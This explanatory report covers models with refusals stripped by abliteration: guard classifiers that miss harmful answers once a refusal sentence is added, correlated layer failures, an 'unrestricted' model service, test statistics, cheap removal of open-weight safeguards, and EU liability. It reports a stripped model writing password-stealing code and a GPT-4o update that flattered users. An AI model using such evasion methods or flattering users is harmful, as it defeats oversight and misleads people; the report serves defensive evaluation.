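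The control used neutral sentences instead, including one that named the capital of France. WildGuard, which other studies use to count refusals, stopped detecting 37.7% of the harmful answers when the added sentence was a refusal and 0.7% when it was neutral.

These are the results with the refusal at the start of the answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Guard (parameters) | Harmful answers flagged (%) | Lost after adding a refusal (points) | Still flagged with all three refusals (%) | Harmless answers flagged (%) |
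|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 67.4 | 37.7 | 29.7 | 2.1 |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 74.1 | 21.7 | 52.4 | 3.0 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 75.5 | 16.0 | 59.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 64.2 | 18.1 | 46.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 62.4 | 6.4 | 56.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 76.6 | 8.9 | 67.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 81.2 | 6.0 | 75.2 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | 71.3 | 5.6 | 65.7 | 4.3 |
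| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | 64.9 | 4.9 | 60.0 | 2.4 |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner were trained on the two unbalanced training sets. The two Nemotron guards were trained on data with a wider variety of safe answers, including explanations and changes of subject. Refusals affected them little more than neutral sentences did. This fits the explanation based on training data but doesn't prove it, because the guards differ in other ways. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3Guard, the guard that flagged the most harmful answers.

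This weakness matters even if nobody is trying to exploit it, because some of the late warnings that Young found in altered models' answers may read like refusals. Feng and colleagues also tested putting the refusal at the end of the answer, and WildGuard lost 19.6% of the harmful answers in the first test and 59.4% in a second one. They inserted the sentences themselves, so the losses may be different when a model writes the whole answer.

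It seems possible to repair the guards without retraining them. The researchers switched off the components in each guard that contributed most to the mistake, similar to how abliteration switches off refusal. Across seven guards, this reduced the average loss in the first test from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards remained about as accurate on ordinary answers.

An organisation choosing a guard should therefore ask whether the guard was trained on answers that refuse and then comply. It can also test whether a refusal changes the guard's verdict by submitting three versions of the same harmful answer: one unchanged, one with an added refusal and one with an added neutral sentence. It should test refusals in every language its staff use, because Feng and colleagues used only English ones.

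However, the smaller Nemotron guard, which lost the least, still missed 35% of the harmful answers before anyone added a refusal. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged the most but also flagged about 5% of the harmless answers, more than twice WildGuard's rate. These false alarms could be a serious nuisance in a busy office, and the rate might be much higher on violent court material.

### Why two layers can fail together

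If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% will get through both. That is correct only if the failures are independent. In general, the share that passes both layers, A and B, is:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

The last term is the probability that B misses a request that A has already missed. It is often higher than B's usual miss rate, because some requests are hard for both layers to catch.

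For example, suppose that 90% of harmful requests are blunt and each layer misses 2% of those. The other 10% are disguised as legitimate work, and each layer misses 82% of them. Each layer then misses 10% overall, but the share that gets past both is:

$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2 \approx 0.068$$

That is nearly seven times the 1% that multiplication gives. The share rises if people learn which requests work. If every harmful request were disguised, about 67% would get through.

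Feng and colleagues give a real example of overlapping errors. WildGuard labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and as a refusal or compliance. Adding a refusal sentence changed the first label from harmful to harmless in 26.5% of trials and the second from compliance to refusal in 33.3%. If the changes were independent, both would happen in about 8.8% of trials, but they happened together in about 16.3%. Both labels come from one model, so errors in separate layers may overlap less.

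A retrained model and its guard could also fail on the same prompt. The model may open with a refusal and then give harmful detail, and a guard that relies on refusal wording is especially likely to let that answer through. Both may also be weak in the same languages if their developers trained them mainly on English.

Layers that use different information are less likely to miss the same harmful requests. A second guard reads the same text as the first, while access control checks who the user is. To measure the combined failure rate, the organisation has to send harmful requests through the whole system and count how many get past every layer.

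### Abliteration's policy gateway

Abliteration, a Palo Alto company named after the technique, sells a permissive model with optional outer guardrails. Its GLM-5.3 model went on sale at the end of August 2026, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026). The company keeps the altered GLM-5.3 weights on its own servers and sells access. In October it added a cheaper model based on one from DeepSeek (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, Gizmodo).

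Customers can add a policy gateway, software that applies their own rules to each request. In *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company lists five possible outcomes: allow, refuse, rewrite, redact (remove sensitive details) or escalate to a person. Rules can vary by group. In the company's examples, a security team gets help with an authorised attack test, while the gateway removes personal details from a request about a patient's records.

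The gateway would make a policy easy to revise and audit. According to *Policy Gateway*, customers can simulate a new policy, try it on a small share of requests and have the software undo it automatically if problems surge. Each decision comes with a reason code. Prices start at $300 a month for 60 million tokens (pieces of text), with audit logs kept for 30 days. That may be too short for a court whose cases last months.

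Rewriting is risky for work that has to be faithful to a source. In one of the company's examples, the gateway softens the tone of a customer's message that threatens to sue over a refund. If the new version leaves out the threat, whoever handles the complaint could miss a legal dispute. A court would do better to allow, refuse or escalate each request without changing the text.

The company's slogan, "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't", is true at most for customers who set up a policy. Its documentation, *What is abliteration*, describes governance as opt-in and the basic service as unrestricted. The company recommends the gateway for high-risk uses (*Abliterated AI*, 2026) and tells customers to apply their own moderation and access controls where their work requires them (*Model provider for refusal-heavy workflows*). The gateway can therefore protect a business from misuse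 by its own users, but it does little to protect the public from a customer who intends harm.

Some limits apply to everyone. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Even these limits could obstruct a court, because some of its cases concern those subjects. Much else seems to be available. Wright reports that TechCrunch got the company's AI to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help with cultivating a dangerous pathogen. This is evidence about the model and doesn't show how well a gateway policy would have worked.

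The company's privacy terms protect confidential security work, but they could also leave investigators without the records they need to examine abuse. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company stores neither prompts nor answers for ordinary access and requires no standard identity check. The company argues that identity checks are poor at separating legitimate from abusive use.

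Critics object to the business itself. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the new model a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in altered models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, finds it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. A co-founder, Devon, replied that defenders need to imitate attackers in order to move quickly.

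Closing this service would remove a convenient way to use an altered version of GLM-5.3, which matters because running such a large model takes expensive hardware. The capability would still be available, because other altered versions are already public.

There appears to be no published independent test of the gateway. A customer would therefore have to measure, on its own work, how many harmful requests the gateway stops, how many legitimate ones it blocks and how much delay it adds.

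## Testing a rebuilt model and deciding who may have it

Before anyone uses a rebuilt model, it has to handle legitimate work better than the original and harmful requests better than the stripped version, which has had its refusals removed. The organisation can check both by running all three versions on the same prompts.

### What to test

The five measurements in *Ablating Safety* leave out tone and near-identical requests on either side of a boundary. A fuller test for the criminal court with the invented policy could have these parts:

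| Part of the test | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks | Translate a violent passage from a judgment | A refusal, a deflection or a missing detail |
| Requests near the boundary | Translate a threatening letter, or write a similar one | Refusing the translation or writing the new letter |
| Harmful requests outside the purpose | Help with a scam | Any useful help |
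| Ordinary ability | Summarise a tax ruling | A serious error |
| Tone | Replies to all of the above | Unrequested warnings, moralising, flattery or padding |

The court should set a limit for each kind of failure before it sees any results. If it has put filters around the model, it needs to test with them on, to see what staff can get from the system, and with them off, to see what someone who copied the weights could get.

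It should also run each prompt several times. This matters most for harmful requests, since a user who gets a refusal can simply ask again. If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability p, the probability of getting at least one in k attempts is:

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a harmful request has a 10% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. The average failure rate is a fair summary for legitimate tasks, but for harmful requests the court should also report the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer at least once.

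Every part of the test has to cover every language that staff use, ideally with the same passages in each. If the model is open to the public, the test also needs harmful requests in other languages, because the public will use languages that staff don't.

### How many prompts are enough

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the probability that n independent prompts reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

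$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well once n is above about 30.

| Prompts with no failures | Highest true failure rate consistent with the result (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 |
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

*Ablating Safety* uses ten harmful prompts. A model that refuses all ten could still help with about a quarter of such requests, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the model refuses all of 300 prompts, the limit falls to 1.0%, but with one failure in 300 it is about 1.6%.

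These limits apply separately to each group the court wants to draw conclusions about. If it divides 300 prompts equally among four languages and sees no failures, the limit for each language is about 3.9%. With six subjects instead, the limit for each is about 5.8%.

Repeated runs add less information than new prompts. Suppose the court collects N answers by running each prompt m times, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. The answers are worth roughly this many independent ones:

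$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In the Swiss court benchmark, chance accounted for about 41% of the variation after correction, so ρ, the correlation between answers to the same prompt, was about 0.59. At that value, three answers to each of 300 prompts carry about as much information as 413 independent answers, not 900. If there are no failures, ρ can't be estimated from the data, and the cautious choice is to count only the 300 prompts.

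The acceptable failure rate depends on who will use the model. If court staff make ten harmful requests a year, a 1% failure rate means about one harmful answer a decade. At the same rate, a public service that receives 10,000 such requests a day would give about 100 harmful answers a day.

### An invented result

Suppose the court uses 300 different prompts for each row of this table. All the numbers are invented.

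| Failure | Limit (%) | Original (%) | Stripped (%) | Rebuilt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses or deflects a legitimate task | 3 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds a warning to a legitimate answer | 3 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Refuses a permitted request near the boundary | 5 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| Carries out a forbidden request near the boundary | 5 | 6 | 70 | 2 |
| Helps with a harmful request outside court work | 10 | 6 | 55 | 24 |
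| Makes a serious error in ordinary work | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rebuilt model fails the test because it helps with four times as many unrelated harmful requests as the original. Allowing for chance, the true rate at which it helps with them is between about 19% and 29%, far above the limit. Clerks would probably still be very happy with it, since it rarely refuses their work, seldom lectures them and keeps to the court's own boundary better than the original did.

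This would not show in an overall score, because the average failure rate across the six rows falls from 8.5% for the original model to 5.5% for the rebuilt one. The court should therefore require a pass in every row.

A small test could also have missed the problem. With ten harmful prompts instead of 300, a model with a true failure rate of 24% has about a 27% chance of failing at most once, which would make it appear to meet the 10% limit.

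In this example, the likely cause is that the new training covered only requests close to court work. Since all three versions were given the same prompts, the court can list the harmful requests that the original refused and the rebuilt model answered, and see which subjects the training missed. After retraining, the court needs to test the model with new harmful prompts, because a model adjusted until it passes the old ones may still fail on others.

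If retraining doesn't fix the problem, the court could add a guard model and test the whole system again, or go back to the original model with a better system prompt.

### Checking the judges

People can't read thousands of answers, so a judge model will do most of the labelling. Automatic methods give conflicting results on refusals, especially in altered models, so the organisation has to compare the judge's labels with human labels.

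In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared several automatic judges with human labels on a small scale. Two people labelled 20 models' answers to the same ten prompts and agreed on 195 of the 200 answers. The correlation with the human refusal counts was about 0.98 for GPT-5, about 0.75 for phrase matching, and negative for GPT-oss. These correlations used the number of refusals per model, so a judge could score well while mislabelling individual answers, as long as its mistakes cancelled out.

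Models in the same study judged their own answers badly, so a rebuilt model should never grade itself. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 classified nearly all of their replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that GPT-5 classified as compliance.

Staff also need to read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. If they read only the ones it flagged, they will find its false alarms but never its misses. Misses weaken the statistics as well. If a judge recognises a share s of harmful answers, the upper limit becomes roughly:

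$$\frac{p_{\max}}{s}$$

WildGuard detected about 67% of harmful answers in one of the tests by Feng and colleagues. At that detection rate, if it flagged no answers to 300 prompts, the upper limit on the true rate of harmful answers would be about 1.5%, instead of the 1.0% for a judge that detects every harmful answer.

### Why published guardrails don't last

Anyone who downloads a rebuilt model can remove its new guardrails, as the organisation removed the old ones. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model’s safeguards. They think developers can at best make removal burdensome.

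The stripped model's test results give a rough idea of what a published copy could become. In the invented example, the court would have to assume that someone could raise the rebuilt model's unsafe compliance from 24% back to at least 55%. The figure could be higher, because the court tried to limit the damage when it removed refusals, and other people might not.

So far, removing guardrails has not taken much time or money. Casper and colleagues report that, in tests by outside researchers, the best defences withstood only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, where each step is one update to the model's weights. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the gap is smaller than it sounds because one step can use many examples. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Defences that last longer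 tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that two defences against harmful fine-tuning often failed against simpler attacks. They also found that an additional defence reduced the attacks' success by only 10–20%.

### Building safety in earlier

Safety may last longer if the developer builds it into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on versions of SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The versions differed in their pretraining data, which combined some or all of these ingredients:

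- text that a filter had classified as safe
- unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material
- tags marking which text was harmful
- conversations in which a model refuses

The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after a temporary edit that removed a refusal direction. The version with all four ingredients changed least and still refused most of the harmful requests after the edit. The version with only filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful requests than any other version before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterward. A high refusal rate before release therefore poorly predicts how well the refusals will survive such an edit.

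The result is encouraging but weak. The edit did not change Qwen3's refusals, whereas Hadetskyi and colleagues reduced those of Qwen3-8B by up to 38.9 percentage points. The edit was therefore probably milder than what current tools can do. The researchers did not try harmful fine-tuning, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model may not behave like a 70-billion-parameter one.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that safety depends less on refusals. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering the pretraining data greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering, but it doesn't seem to give lasting protection for simpler tendencies, such as refusing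 harmful requests. One attempt at filtering with gpt-oss was ineffective.

A prompt can also supply knowledge that a model lacks. A model that had learned little about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers included a relevant textbook or scientific paper in the prompt. This is a serious gap because many models can now search the web.

A court can choose a starting model whose developer filtered the pretraining data, since it can't filter that data itself. It would lose little, because clerks don't need information on growing pathogens. A security team would have a harder choice, because defenders and attackers often need the same knowledge.

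Developers' documentation gives buyers little help with this. Casper and colleagues examined reports on ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Six reports mentioned some form of safe data selection, though in some cases this meant later safety training. None mentioned training to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss had published tests of its behavior after harmful fine-tuning. The other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

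### In-house, gated or public

An organisation with a rebuilt model can keep it to itself, let others use it on a server, give the weights to selected people, or publish them.

| Choice | Who holds the weights | Can the organisation withdraw it? | Can it see misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house use | The organisation | Yes | Yes, if it keeps logs and reads them |
| Hosted access | The organisation | Yes | Yes, if it keeps logs and reads them |
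| Gated download | Approved recipients | Only by asking them to delete their copies | No |
| Publication | Anyone | No | No |

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts more easily than one it has released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not recall in the same way.

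Gated download gives only limited control over a model. The organisation can check who applicants are and make them sign an agreement, but each recipient then has a complete copy that they could alter or pass on. If applicants only have to click "accept", the gate hardly screens anyone.

The Swiss court withheld its altered weights, but Wuhrmann and colleagues offer the test set, TF-RefusalBench, to researchers under an agreement. The agreement forbids redistribution and unrelated use because the test set collects the most disturbing passages from the court's rulings. Other courts can therefore test their own models without receiving the altered weights.

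Withholding the weights probably prevents little misuse, since an altered version of the same Llama model is already public and complied with more harmful requests than the court's version did. Withholding them was still the right decision, because clerks gain nothing from publication and the court could never undo it. Outsiders can't verify the results without the weights, but the court could partly make up for this by letting independent testers send prompts to the model on the court's machines.

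The tool the court used saves the edit as a LoRA adapter, a file much smaller than the full weights. Because the original Llama is public, anyone who obtained the adapter could recreate the altered model. The court therefore has to protect the adapter as carefully as it would the full weights.

If an organisation wants to publish its model, Casper and colleagues recommend widening access in stages and watching for unexpected uses at each stage. The court could start with a few clerks, then let another court use the model through a server, and only then consider sharing the weights. Each new group of users would need its own harmful-request test, because they may use the model for different purposes or in different languages.

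### How Hugging Face applies its policy

Most people who publish an altered model do so on Hugging Face, so its policy matters more than most national rules. In May 2026, NPR reported that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in Transformer, that the site had hosted more than 6,500 in July. That count also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the two figures don't show how fast the number of abliterated models grew.

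Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model stripped of its refusals does not necessarily break this rule, because someone may have removed them for another purpose. The easiest evidence of a model's purpose is how its maker advertises it.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the site still hosted another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator, who said it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other developers' models openly marketed for offensive security also remained available, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model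 and left the others.

"Offensive security" can mean authorised testing as well as crime, which may explain some of the inconsistency. But a policy that mainly catches incriminating names is easy to get around by choosing a less suggestive one. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove models' guardrails themselves, but argues that mass distribution of such models is a different matter.

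One milder measure is a tag for sensitive material. According to Hugging Face, the tag makes a warning appear before a visitor sees a model's page, but the visitor can click through the warning or turn it off permanently. Hugging Face can also act against uploads that fall outside its listed categories. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in platforms' terms, notes that the clause that allows this doesn't define the criteria, the process or any notice to the user. An organisation that publishes a rebuilt model there can't be sure that the site will keep it, or that it will remove stripped copies other people make from it.

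Removing abliterated models from one site would not end their supply. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available even if platforms take the models down.

### Who is legally responsible

The EU is about to make software makers more clearly liable for harm. Its rules on defective products date from 1985, and it updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's page *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that from that date software, including AI, counts as a product, and a business that supplies it can be liable for damage without being at fault. Faulty updates and missing security updates can also create liability while the manufacturer still controls the software.

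According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive will make a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

The directive's key provision for altered models is Article 8, which treats as a manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available. A company that removes Llama's guardrails, rebuilds them and sells the result would therefore probably be liable for defects that its changes caused. Courts have not yet decided whether removing refusals is a "substantial" modification, but the Swiss court's edit, which raised unsafe compliance from 14.5% to 55.5%, would be hard to describe as minor. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it may not cover a hobbyist who publishes a stripped model for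 free, although other laws still could.

The details depend on national law, and some countries are late. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance instead of compensating people afterwards. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, and takes on a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that. Under this test, a person could make a model far more dangerous without taking on those duties, although separate rules apply to high-risk uses.

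The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that might have filled some of the gaps. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

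The Swiss court is outside the EU and doesn't sell its model, so Swiss law would normally determine who is legally responsible for harm caused by its internal use. Whoever that is, the court can give one person the authority to approve the test results, decide who gets access and switch the model off.
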